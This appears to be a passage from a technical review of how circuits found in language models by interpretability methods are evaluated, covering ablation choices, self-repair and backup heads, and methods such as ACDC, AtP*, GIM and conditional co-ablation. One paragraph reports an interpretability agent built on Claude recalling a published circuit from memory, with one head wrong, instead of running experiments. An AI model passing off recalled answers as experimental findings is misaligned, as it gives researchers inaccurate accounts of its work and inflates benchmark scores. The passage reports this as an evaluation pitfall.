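Random edits may produce circuits that no real method would return, so Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with the outputs of the four discovery methods. They ran each method 30 times per task and required circuits of the same size as the reference. On the four tasks with published circuits, these shares of pairs were misranked:

| Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
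|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The misranking rates of 13.2% to 24.4% under resample ablation are higher than those for edited circuits, but the losses in Q are smaller. The median loss was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. On a task with one answer per prompt, Q is computed from 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Geng and colleagues computed F and Q on different prompts and counted every reversal, however small. Many of these reversals could therefore be sampling noise between circuits that are about equally good.

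KL divergence and Q also measure different things. A small change in probabilities can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied, and a large change can leave a confident answer the same, so some reversals would occur even with unlimited prompts and no distortion. The large losses under zero ablation are harder to explain this way.

### Restoring the missing signals

If context distortion causes misranking, restoring some of the original signals should correct it. Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs from the discovery outputs. To exclude the most fragile cases, they required a loss of at least 0.5 percentage points and a wrong ranking on both sets of prompts. They then proceeded as follows:

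1. Run the intact model on each prompt and store the signals on all edges.
2. Choose some components at random. Wherever a circuit leaves out an edge into one of them, supply the stored signal instead of the replacement.
3. Recompute F for both circuits and check whether the better one now scores higher.
4. If it does, repeat the same restoration on the held-out prompts.

They tried ten random choices at each of five sizes, from 80% of the eligible components down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one choice corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. These included 49 of the 50 cases that had gone wrong under resample ablation, so activations from real prompts can distort the context too. In 60 cases, restoring at the 5% level was enough, which typically meant restoring 17 edges into a single component.

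This is good evidence that the rankings depend on signals from outside the circuits, but weaker evidence that restoring the *right* signals made the difference. Each case allowed up to 50 attempts, and two circuits can be ranked in only two ways. Geng and colleagues say they ran no matched random controls. A useful control would be to apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs and count how often it makes the ranking wrong. If that also happened in most cases, the 96 would mainly show that close rankings are easy to overturn.

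Restoration can also work by filling a gap in the circuit. The stored signals come from a model that has already processed the prompt, so they may contain parts of the answer that the circuit could not compute. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and present restoration as a diagnosis, not a better faithfulness score. They suggest that discovery methods record which outside inputs a circuit needs and test whether the sources of those inputs belong in the circuit.

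### How much of this is redundancy

The InterpBench models provide a partial answer, because their training penalises spare routes. If redundancy were the main cause of misranking, they should show much less of it. Pooling the pairs of edited circuits within each group gives these rates:

| Models | Resample | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks with published circuits | 5.7% | 32.1% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks | 3.1% | 33.2% |

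Under zero ablation the rates are almost equal, so redundancy is unlikely to be the main cause there. Under resample ablation, the rate is nearly twice as high for models that learned without the penalty. Redundancy may account for some of that difference, but the two groups also differ in their tasks and in the circuits that Geng and colleagues compared.

Redundancy can still make a close match fail when a method misses every member of a redundant group. Suppose a task takes nine steps in a row. One component performs each of the first eight, and either of two parallel components can perform the ninth, so the reference has ten components. A gradient method may find the first eight and miss both parallel ones, as in the earlier toy model. The circuit then has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.8 and a faithfulness of 0. Adding either missing component to the circuit raises its faithfulness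 to 1.0, though ablating either one alone in the intact model changes nothing. The missing edge in the agreement task is different, because removing it alone damages the intact model.

Redundancy also best explains the failed necessity test in the indirect object task, where the Name Movers were the right heads but other heads compensated for their loss.

Q can't detect the opposite error, in which redundancy makes the wrong circuit succeed. Geng and colleagues concede that a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, because Q measures behaviour under an intervention. For example, testing the toy circuit {b} switches the backup on, so {b} would have a high Q and a high F. The pair {a}, {b} might then not count as misranked, even though only a produces the answer in the intact model.

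## Methods that find components hidden by self-repair

Most discovery methods change one component at a time, so self-repair hides both main components and backups from them. Several newer methods recover some of the hidden importance of main components and parallel paths. Finding an idle backup usually requires a second measurement, taken after part of the model has been removed.

### Why standard search misses backups

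ACDC works backward from the output and deletes each edge whose removal raises the KL divergence from the intact model by less than a set threshold. On GPT-2 small this can take about 32,000 tests, one for each edge.

ACDC's results are usually correct but incomplete. On Greater-Than, Conmy and colleagues report that it kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Every head in the IOI circuit they display belongs to the published 26. The missing heads are among the backup and negative heads, which the contextual decomposition paper describes as hard to find with rival methods, including ACDC.

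The order in which ACDC tests edges helps explain the missing backups. It tests later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. Among the edges that lead directly to the output, it tests those from six of the eight backups (11.9, 11.2, 10.10, 10.6, 10.2 and 10.1) before it reaches the first Name Mover, 10.0. All three Name Movers are still working then, so cutting a backup's edge changes little and ACDC tends to discard it. Once most backups are gone, the Name Movers are hard to replace, so ACDC keeps them. Testing in the opposite order could remove Name Movers and keep backups, as it did with the toy pair.

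ACDC may delete negative heads, which suppress the right answer, for another reason. It deletes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence from the intact model's output by less than a threshold. If earlier deletions have already weakened the right answer, cutting an edge from a negative head brings the output closer to the intact model's, so the divergence falls and ACDC deletes the edge.

Attribution patching is much faster. It estimates the effect of replacing a component's value as

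(value on the other prompt − value on this prompt) × slope of the output.

Two forward passes supply the values and one backward pass supplies every slope, but all three passes use the intact model. A backup that writes nothing on either prompt scores zero because its two values are equal. Parallel paths at a ceiling also score zero, as in the toy model.

### AtP\* and GradDrop

Patching every component one at a time is infeasible in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a 1,024-token prompt. They use attribution patching as a first filter, then patch the top candidates directly. The direct patching shows which components the filter overrated, but it can't recover those the filter missed. Their method, AtP\*, corrects two causes of such misses.

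The first is saturation. When an attention weight is close to 1, a small change in the attention score hardly changes it, although substituting the score from another prompt might bring it close to 0. AtP\* therefore recomputes the attention weights with the replacement query or key and uses slopes only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. The correction has little to do with redundancy, but it accounted for most of the improvement among attention components on a factual prompt in Pythia-12B.

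The other cause is cancellation, which self-repair produces. Suppose ablating a component has a direct effect of −1.00 and a later layer restores 0.90, so the true total effect is −0.10. If the slopes overestimate the repair by 10%, as 0.99, the estimated total is −0.01, and the component looks ten times less important than it is.

GradDrop, the part of AtP\* that deals with cancellation, repeats the backward pass once for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer's output each time. In a model with ten layers, the example works out like this:

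| Layer whose gradient GradDrop blocks | Size of the estimate |
|---|---|
| the component's own layer | 0 |
| the layer that does the repair | 1.00 |
| each of the other eight | 0.01 |

GradDrop adds the sizes and divides by the number of layers minus one, which gives 1.08 / 9 = 0.12, so the component is no longer hidden. This requires one backward pass per layer instead of one in total.

Kramár and colleagues checked the estimates against real patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three most serious misses among Pythia-12B's neurons. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if later components had compensated for most of the loss. The third had no direct effect, so the cancellation must have happened elsewhere,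 presumably between two indirect routes.

GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because a component's effects may cancel on one prompt but not on another. For attention components on a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the saturation fix without GradDrop.

AtP\* also aims to estimate the total effect, so it should give a low rank to any head whose loss the model fully repairs. Kramár and colleagues accept that such heads could be counted as further misses, and suggest that GradDrop reduces the problem because one of its terms leaves out the later response. GradDrop helps less with idle backups, because blocking a gradient changes how the method calculates slopes, but the model has still run normally with the backup idle.

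Their safety check has the same gap. After setting aside the top candidates, they patch random subsets of the rest and put an upper bound on the largest individual effect they could have missed. Even a very tight bound does not rule out a backup that has no effect on its own.

### GIM

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) is the corrected gradient mentioned earlier in connection with softmax redundancy. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, the retitled version of their *GIM* paper, change the backward pass in three ways:

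1. They recompute each softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the attention weights before they calculate slopes.
2. They hold the normalisation factor constant, which removes the rescaling that makes a lost component look less important.
3. Where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, they halve the gradient.

The third change corrects double counting. If an input of 3 produces a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15, setting the input to zero reduces their product from 180 to 0. The ordinary gradient estimate of this drop is 360, because it counts the input's effect once through the query and again through the key.

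Three positions with weights 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and values 1, 1 and 0 show the effect of temperature. The slope of the output with respect to the first score is the product of the first and third weights, about 0.005, because shifting weight between the first two positions doesn't change the output. Doubling the temperature changes the weights to about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, and the product rises to 0.031. The higher temperature also halves every slope, but this doesn't affect the comparison between scores. If the first score falls, more of its weight now moves to the third position, as it would if both redundant scores fell together.

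For circuit discovery, Edin and colleagues use these gradients in ordinary edge attribution patching, so the method should still need only about two forward passes and one backward pass. On the MIB benchmark, GIM averaged 2.13 on the measure that rewards strong performance, compared with 1.56 for the best version of EAP-IG and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. On the measure of distance from the intact model, it scored about the same as EAP-IG.

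A circuit that matched the model would score 1 on the first measure, so a score of 2.13 means the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling helpful components from harmful ones, since the first measure uses the sign of each importance score and the second ignores it. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that GIM finds more of the redundant parts. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, GIM scored 2.24, slightly less than the 2.30 from patching each edge individually.

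Their own ablation study suggests that the softmax correction contributes least. They ran it on a different problem, scoring input words by their influence on the answer, because that is cheaper. The figures below are for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on yes-or-no questions, where a higher score means that removing the top-ranked words does more damage to the prediction:

| Version of GIM | Score |
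|---|---|
| complete | 0.69 |
| without the temperature change | 0.68 |
| without halving | 0.45 |
| without fixed normalisation | 0.36 |

In a few cases, removing the temperature change improved the score. The temperature change could have a larger effect on circuits, because softmax redundancy mainly hides the components that direct attention, but this study did not measure that.

Edin and colleagues concede that GIM assumes every disturbance affects all the redundant scores together, which is sometimes false. GIM also cannot find an idle backup, because it uses the intact model's activations. They think such a component deserves no credit, so this is hardly a defect by their standard.

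### Noising and denoising together

Chen and colleagues instead combine noising and denoising, so that each recovers the gates that the other leaves incomplete. Comparing the two results also helps identify the type of gate each edge belongs to. In the ideal case, an edge that matters only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that matters only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that matters under both belongs to an ADDER gate. A researcher could then tell which parts of a circuit are replaceable, which a plain list of edges doesn't show.

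Searching in both directions takes roughly twice as many interventions as searching in one. It also produces a larger circuit, because it keeps every edge of an OR gate. The extra edges raise recall against a reference that lists every parallel path, but they do not raise faithfulness.

The combined search still misses an idle backup like the toy component b, which responds only after a is gone.

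### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues look for such backups by ablating the main components first. Their method, conditional co-ablation or CoAx, starts from a set S of main components that the researcher already knows, such as the three Name Movers. It then asks of every other component u whether ablating it matters more once S has gone:

1. Run the intact model, then run it again with only u ablated. The change in the logits is δ(u).
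2. Run the model with S ablated, then with S and u both ablated. The change between these two runs is δ(u | S).
3. Score the component by E(δ(u | S)) − E(δ(u)), where E measures the size of a change.

The measure E is the variance of the logit changes over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts:

E(v) = average of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², with v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ.

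Subtracting v̄ removes any shift that changes all logits equally, since such a shift doesn't affect the prediction. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, and its weights make changes count more for words to which the model assigns high probability.

With only two possible answers, E is proportional to the square of the change in the logit difference. In the toy pair, let S be {a}. Ablating b changes the output by 0 while a is intact and by 2.4 after a is ablated, so b scores 2.4² − 0² = 5.76, up to a constant. A component that always adds 1.0 scores 1² − 1² = 0, because the subtraction removes the importance it already had before a was ablated.

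The score also misses some kinds of repair because it compares only the sizes of effects. A head that lowers the answer by 0.3 before the ablation and raises it by 0.3 afterwards would score about zero, although its role has reversed. A negative head that repairs damage by suppressing less would tend to score below zero, because its effect has shrunk. CoAx therefore searches for components that become more important, and these provide only part of the compensation for the lost Name Movers.

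Scoring the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the Name Movers takes 283 forward passes beyond the intact run and no gradients. On one GPU with 48 prompts, this took under six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

### Why the intact model may not be enough

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to ordinary scores. Their example has a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both with an activation of 1. Let q be 1 while the main components work and 0 when they are gone, and let the model's support for the answer be

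q + (1 − q) × b.

While q is 1, the support is 1 whatever the value of b, and n doesn't appear in the formula. Ablating either b or n therefore changes nothing, and the slope is zero for both. Their activations are also equal, so any score based only on activation, slope and ablation effect is the same for both. When q is set to 0, the support equals b, which is still 1, so the model has repaired itself completely. Ablating b then lowers the support to 0, while ablating n still changes nothing. CoAx gives b a positive score and n a score of zero.

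The proof covers less than it may seem to. Its b has an activation of 1 on every run but no influence, so it is more like one of two parallel paths than an idle head. Denoising would find b, because restoring it alone in a fully ablated model brings the answer back. The argument extends to a backup that writes nothing until it is needed, if that backup is compared with a component that never writes anything. Denoising also fails in that case.

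Real backups also show signs of their role that the proof's three measurements don't capture. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much they attend to the indirect object in the intact model. This ranking alone separated the published backups from other heads with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. The method works only if researchers already know what a name-copying head looks like.

Their other theorem says what the second state adds. For two components, define the interaction as the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

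I(a, b) = δ(a, b) − δ(a) − δ(b).

In the toy pair this is 3.0 − 0.6 − 0 = 2.4. The effect of ablating b after a is then its separate effect plus the interaction, δ(b | a) = δ(b) + I(a, b) = 0 + 2.4. With a second main component c, the sum gains a term for b with c and a term for all three together:

δ(b | a, c) = δ(b) + I(a, b) + I(b, c) + I(a, b, c).

Three Name Movers give seven interaction terms for every candidate. CoAx measures their total without computing them separately, so it can't tell which Name Mover a head backs up. Terms with opposite signs can also cancel in the total. In practice, the pairwise terms contain most of the information. A version that used only those terms reached a ROC-AUC of 0.927, against 0.941 for the full score, but needed 567 passes.

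### Recovering the published backups

Gong and colleagues gave CoAx the three Name Movers and tested whether it ranked the eight published backups above the other 133 heads. Each score below is an average over four samples of prompts:

| Method | Intact model only | Name Movers ablated only | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
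| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

EAP-IG, run on the intact model, reached 0.581. The main comparison, 0.941 for CoAx against 0.665, slightly overstates CoAx's advantage, because the intact-model methods had no information about which heads to remove. The middle column gives a fairer comparison. The method that scored 0.758, which Gong and colleagues call *conditional energy*, uses the same information as CoAx but leaves out the subtraction.

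The last column suggests that comparing two states matters far more than how each state is measured. When used to make this comparison, AtP\* does almost as well as CoAx and needs about 24 forward and 24 backward passes for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. A researcher who already has an attribution method running could get most of the benefit by running it twice.

Despite a ROC-AUC of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads and six of the top twenty were published backups. Some of the others, such as 11.1 and 11.6, may be real backups missing from the published list. CoAx reached a ROC-AUC of 0.983 when Gong and colleagues scored it against the five weak name-copying heads they had identified without ablation.

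Several controls support the result. All eight backups are in the last three layers, so a method could do well just by favouring late heads. CoAx still scored 0.909 when ranking only the heads in those layers. The ranking also changed little when zero ablation was replaced with three other kinds of ablation, which gave scores of 0.961 to 0.974.

Freezing only the LayerNorm divisor at its intact value raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads turned negative. Rescaling had made unrelated heads look more important after the ablation, so removing it made the backups easier to distinguish from the other heads.

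The most convincing control varies the choice of S. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they moved the output. With these sets as S, CoAx averaged about 0.40, below the 0.5 of a random ranking, so general damage to the model doesn't reveal the backups.

The method's main limitation is that the researcher has to supply the first circuit. Leaving heads out of this set does little harm, since the score was 0.94 with only one Name Mover and 0.97 with two. Including unrelated heads is worse. Adding one to the three Name Movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. A discovery method that returns many false positives would therefore be a poor source for S.

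### Four scores, four rankings

A ROC-AUC against published labels is a structural score, so Gong and colleagues added causal tests. In the completion test, they start with a circuit that lacks the backups and add the eight heads that a method ranks highest. They then ablate the Name Movers in both the circuit and the full model. They measure incompleteness as the gap between how much the logit difference falls in the circuit and how much it falls in the full model, whereas Wang and colleagues compare the logit differences that remain after ablation.

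The knockout test runs the other way. They remove the Name Movers and the eight chosen heads from the full model, and measure how far the logit difference ends up from its value when they remove the Name Movers and the published backups. Lower is better in the last two columns:

| Source of the eight heads | ROC-AUC | Published backups among them | Incompleteness | Distance from the published knockout |
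|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAx | 0.941 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| CoAx with a ratio instead of a difference | 0.984 | 5.75 | 0.26 | 0.99 |
| Co-activation | 0.93 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| Conditional energy | 0.758 | 1 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop, intact model | 0.665 | 0 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random heads | – | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Published backups | – | 8 | 0.30 | 0 |

(Without any added heads, incompleteness is 0.47. Fractions of a head are averages over samples.)

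*Co-activation* ranks heads by how closely the strength of their output follows that of the Name Movers from prompt to prompt. It nearly equals CoAx on ROC-AUC without ablating anything. But it does badly on both causal tests, and knocking out the heads it selects gives a result further from the published knockout than knocking out randomly chosen heads does. Much of its structural success seems to come from depth, since its ROC-AUC drops to 0.776 when only heads in the last three layers are compared. Heads that are active on the same prompts may do quite different jobs, including opposite ones.

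Conditional energy closes the completeness gap better than CoAx, and better than the published backups, but only one of its eight heads is a published backup. It selects heads that have a large effect in the damaged model, and these can give the circuit a response of the right size even if they aren't the heads that take over. The AtP\* row is a clearer example, since none of its heads is a published backup, yet they reduce incompleteness to 0.31, about the same as the 0.30 for the published backups.

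Ablating a single set is a weak test of completeness because the score compares one number from the circuit with one from the model, and many groups of heads can make those two numbers agree. Wang and colleagues asked for agreement over *every* set K, which would be much harder to satisfy by accident.

The logit difference after CoAx's knockout is 0.99 away from the published knockout's on average, which is large compared with the intact model's 2.57, although Gong and colleagues describe the match as close. Removing the Name Movers alone leaves a logit difference of 2.29, and removing the published backups as well leaves 1.27, so a method that removed no heads beyond the Name Movers would differ by only about 1.0 on average. The full output distribution supports CoAx better, with a KL divergence from the published knockout of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for both random heads and co-activation.

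The amount of damage would be an even worse guide, because it would rank AtP\* first by a wide margin even though AtP\* found none of the backups. Removing the Name Movers together with the published backups leaves the model choosing the right name 71% of the time, compared with 78% for the heads CoAx found and 18% for those AtP\* found.

Measuring the loss from freezing the chosen heads after the Name Movers are removed has a similar problem. The loss was 0.90 for CoAx's heads and 0.57 for the published backups, but 1.97 for the heads chosen by co-activation. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by the change in their direct contribution to the answer, which is close to how Wang and colleagues first identified the backups. That ranking had a ROC-AUC of 0.971 and a freezing loss of 1.62, and its top eight heads repeatedly included the negative head 10.7. Freezing 10.7 holds it at full suppression,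 which lowers the answer, so the loss doesn't show that 10.7 is a backup.

### Other mechanisms and other models

No other circuit has a published list of backups, so Gong and colleagues needed a different target elsewhere. They ablated a set of main heads, froze one other head at its intact output, and counted any further loss as the repair that head would have supplied. They did this for four sets, each with three prompt templates, and compared the repair with CoAx's scores on separate prompts:

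| Heads ablated first | Mean rank correlation with measured repair |
|---|---|
| Name Movers | 0.204 |
| Induction Heads | 0.193 |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 0.066 |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.030 |

The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but weak, with an overall mean of 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). Even for the Name Movers, where CoAx separates the published backups well, its ranking is a poor guide to how much repair each head supplies. This may be partly because most heads repair almost nothing, so their order is mostly noise. Freezing one head at a time also lets the remaining backups compensate, which makes the measurement of each head's repair less accurate.

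The tests on eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.1 8B, used repeated sequences of random tokens. Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads from each model, then ten more heads chosen by each method, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the repeated tokens. Removing the ten heads chosen by CoAx worsened prediction 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as removing ten random heads across the eight models.

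Other methods did about as well. The table gives the average factor over the six model families, and the same average without Qwen2.5-7B, whose values for three of the methods are far above the rest:

| Source of the ten heads | All six families | Without Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 6.86 | 3.76 |
| CoAx | 6.70 | 3.55 |
| Attribution patching | 6.59 | 3.43 |
| Single ablation | 4.20 | 4.41 |
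| The model's next-strongest induction heads | 3.75 | 3.77 |
| Co-activation | 2.63 | 2.86 |

AtP\*, which uses only the intact model, has the highest average over all six families. Without Qwen, plain single ablation ranks first and CoAx fourth. These rankings also rely on raw damage, which gave the wrong order on the indirect object task. CoAx beat random heads in eight models, which shows that it finds heads that matter for the task once the main ones are removed, but not that those heads are backups. The direct evidence that CoAx finds backups still comes from one small model and a list of eight heads.

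## Which score to trust when they diverge

Structural and causal scores measure different things, so neither can overrule the other in general. Which one to rely on depends on what a researcher wants to claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How redundancy can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| These parts suffice for the behaviour | faithfulness under several kinds of ablation | the test can switch on a part that is normally idle |
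| Removing these parts disables the behaviour | a necessity test, plus completeness | single ablations miss the spare parts that fill in |
| The intact model uses these parts | contributions measured in the intact run | faithfulness and necessity both describe a damaged model |
| This search method recovers known circuits | a structural score, once the reference has passed a causal test | the reference may list backups or leave them out |

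### Matching the evidence to the claim

Whether a circuit suffices depends on what the rest of the model outputs during the test. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published IOI circuit's faithfulness is 0.96 under mean ablation, 0.64 under resample ablation and 0.91 under Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which replaces outputs with the constants that harm performance least. So the circuit's 26 heads do nearly the whole task if the other heads output their averages, but much less of it if those heads output values from another prompt. A claim of sufficiency should name the ablation, and it is much stronger if it holds under several.

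Changing the scoring formula is a weaker check. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits that discovery methods had found in pretrained models, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%). The gap between the two circuits was 5 percentage points or more in only 144 of these. The prompts should vary too because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a circuit can match the model on one prompt while computing a quite different function.

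Researchers who want to claim that removing some parts disables a behaviour should test this by removing them the way they intend to in practice. If the behaviour survives, the claim is false, whatever made up for the loss. The amount of damage is harder to interpret. As with the IOI circuit, removing the Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing everything, but Shi and colleagues found this only when they replaced activations with those from prompts with similar words swapped in, not under zero ablation. Researchers can also use completeness to check whether the circuit accounts for any performance that survives.

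To show that the intact model uses a part, researchers need to measure what that part contributes in an ordinary run. If the part works through other parts, they also need path patching. The Name Movers count as used on this evidence, even though they fail a test of necessity.

A structural score is the right measure of whether a search method recovers known circuits, because a method that finds a different working circuit hasn't recovered the known one. For the score to be reliable, the known circuit itself has to work. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the published acronym circuit agreed with its model on 88% of answers, but the Docstring circuit performed so badly that a low structural score against it is weak evidence against a method.

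### Published circuits as answer keys

A reference can also list the right heads but describe them wrongly. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to run experiments on the components of published circuits and describe what each one did. GPT-5 compared these descriptions with those in six human analyses.

Some disagreements exposed problems in the human analysis. One analysis had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 passages from The Pile, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label may be more accurate for the name prompts it was based on. A wrong label doesn't change a circuit's precision or recall, but it can mislead anyone who uses the labels to separate main heads from backups.

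Memorisation is a more direct threat to structural scores. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number without running an experiment, though it included head 1.4, which is not in the published circuit. A discovery method built on a language model could therefore score well on famous circuits by remembering them. Haklay and colleagues tested for this by mixing noise into the agent's experimental results. Accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than 70% of the results, so memory alone didn't explain the agent's performance, but it may have helped at lower noise levels.

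They also propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour. They used this to score how well published circuits sort heads into groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. Higher scores mean that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. The published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, so the published groupings reflect something real, but only loosely. On the acronym task, the agent's best run scored 0.30, against 0.16 for the published grouping.

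### Where researchers disagree

Hanna and colleagues prioritize faithfulness over overlap. Their best argument is that a circuit that can't do the task can't explain how the model does it, however many of the right parts it contains. *PAHQ* (2025), which speeds up ACDC with lower-precision arithmetic, cites their findings as its reason for reporting faithfulness alongside the older measures.

Geng and colleagues reply that faithfulness can favour the worse of two circuits, so it can't be trusted to choose between them. But they judge which circuit is worse by how it behaves under resample ablation, which is itself a causal test. Their results are a reason not to rely on one faithfulness score, but they don't justify going back to overlap. The two positions are compatible in practice, because a researcher can reasonably reject a circuit for low faithfulness under several ablations without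 treating a small difference between two high scores as a good reason to prefer one circuit.

Other researchers object to using any single reference circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that one task can have several working circuits, and Rai and colleagues argue that a model may use different mechanisms for different prompts. In their task about objects in boxes, the edge overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 between circuits for neighbouring positions in the list, but 0.41 between circuits for the first and eighth positions. They suggest grouping prompts by the edges that matter for each, then finding a separate circuit for every group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

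The main reply, from Bayat Makou and colleagues, is that circuits with different edges can carry out the same mechanism. But giving up reference circuits altogether would remove a check that doesn't depend on the ablation. It seems better to keep them, accept more than one, and record which prompts each applies to.

Gong and colleagues want an explanation to include the components that take over after each removal. Their argument is strong because a circuit that describes only the intact model can wrongly predict the result of the ablation used to test it. Edin and colleagues' objection that idle components should get no credit applies only to explaining the intact model's answer. Including the backups is also difficult in practice because different removals may activate different ones, and conditional co-ablation examines one chosen removal at a time.

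### Using several tests together

The three strict tests of Shi and colleagues are the most formal. A circuit fails the sufficiency test, which they call equivalence, if there is good evidence that it outperforms the intact model on fewer than 40% or more than 60% of prompts. They call the necessity test independence. To test minimality, they add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of the added edges. An original edge counts as unnecessary if removing it doesn't reliably have a larger effect than removing the added edge.

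| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

(The caption to their own table gives the ticks and crosses the wrong way round.)

The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's. For example, a circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 2.0 too high on half the prompts and 2.0 too low on the rest passes. A pass means only that the test found no significant difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

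The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it can miss an edge's role when another edge can compensate. Shi and colleagues could individually remove about half of the Greater-Than edges and a fifth of the IOI edges with little effect on faithfulness. Some of those edges may be useless, but others may be backups for one another.

The published IOI and Greater-Than circuits were also more faithful than random circuits made of complete input-to-output paths and containing 90% of the model's edges, presumably because a random circuit fails if it lacks even a few essential edges. The other two published circuits from trained models outperformed random circuits with 30% of the edges. A circuit can therefore fail all three strict tests and still be far better than a random one.

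Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used a simpler set of tests. Khadka trained one reinforcement-learning policy to remove edges from GPT-2 small until a small faithful circuit remained, then applied it to seven tasks that it had not seen in training. The tests were:

- **Ground-truth recovery:** how many of the components named in earlier human analyses does the circuit contain?
- **Necessity:** how faithful is the model after the circuit's removal?
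- **Specificity:** how faithful is a random circuit of the same size?

The circuits contained every named component in four of the six tasks with a published list, and missed one in each of the other two. Necessity scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.04 and specificity scores were 0.00. On both measures, zero means no better than a model with every edge cut, which is the desired result.

However, the tests are easier to pass than they seem. The circuits had 480 to 1,175 edges, and ground-truth recovery measures recall but not precision. A circuit that included two thirds of a model's components would contain any three particular components by chance about 30% of the time. A necessity score of zero doesn't rule out backups either, because a large circuit probably includes early edges that every route depends on.

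Specificity is the easiest of the three tests to pass, since a few hundred random edges seldom form a useful path. All 75 circuits found by Bayat Makou and colleagues outperformed each of 100 random edge sets of the same size, although many of the 75 differed from one another. The test therefore doesn't help to choose among circuits that all pass it. None of Khadka's three tests can separate main parts from backups, because none measures contributions in the intact run.

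### Agreement on the model's errors

Zhang and colleagues add a test that an average score can't replace. They split the prompts into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong, then count how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group, which for the second group means the same wrong answer.

GPT-2 small made only 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts, so these errors hardly affect an average over all the prompts. Under mean ablation, the published circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because there are just two candidate names, the circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8% of the model's errors. The circuit therefore does the task well but doesn't explain why the model sometimes fails.

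Guessing between two names would match half of the model's errors, so random noise can raise the share of errors a circuit matches. Under resample ablation, the published IOI circuit matched 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement with the model on correct prompts fell to 91.2%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both numbers. The gap between them can be misleading on its own. For the published Docstring circuit, it shrank from 41 to 8 points under resample ablation, mainly because agreement on correct prompts fell from 77% to 47%.

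Errors tend to occur when the model gives competing answers nearly equal probability, and small disturbances can flip such answers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this explains the gap between errors and correct answers by comparing cases where the probabilities were equally close. The gap narrowed in several settings but remained for every IOI circuit they tested.

A search for the missing parts found 63 combinations of a head and a token position. Adding these to the published circuit raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, while agreement on correct prompts fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to 17–41%.

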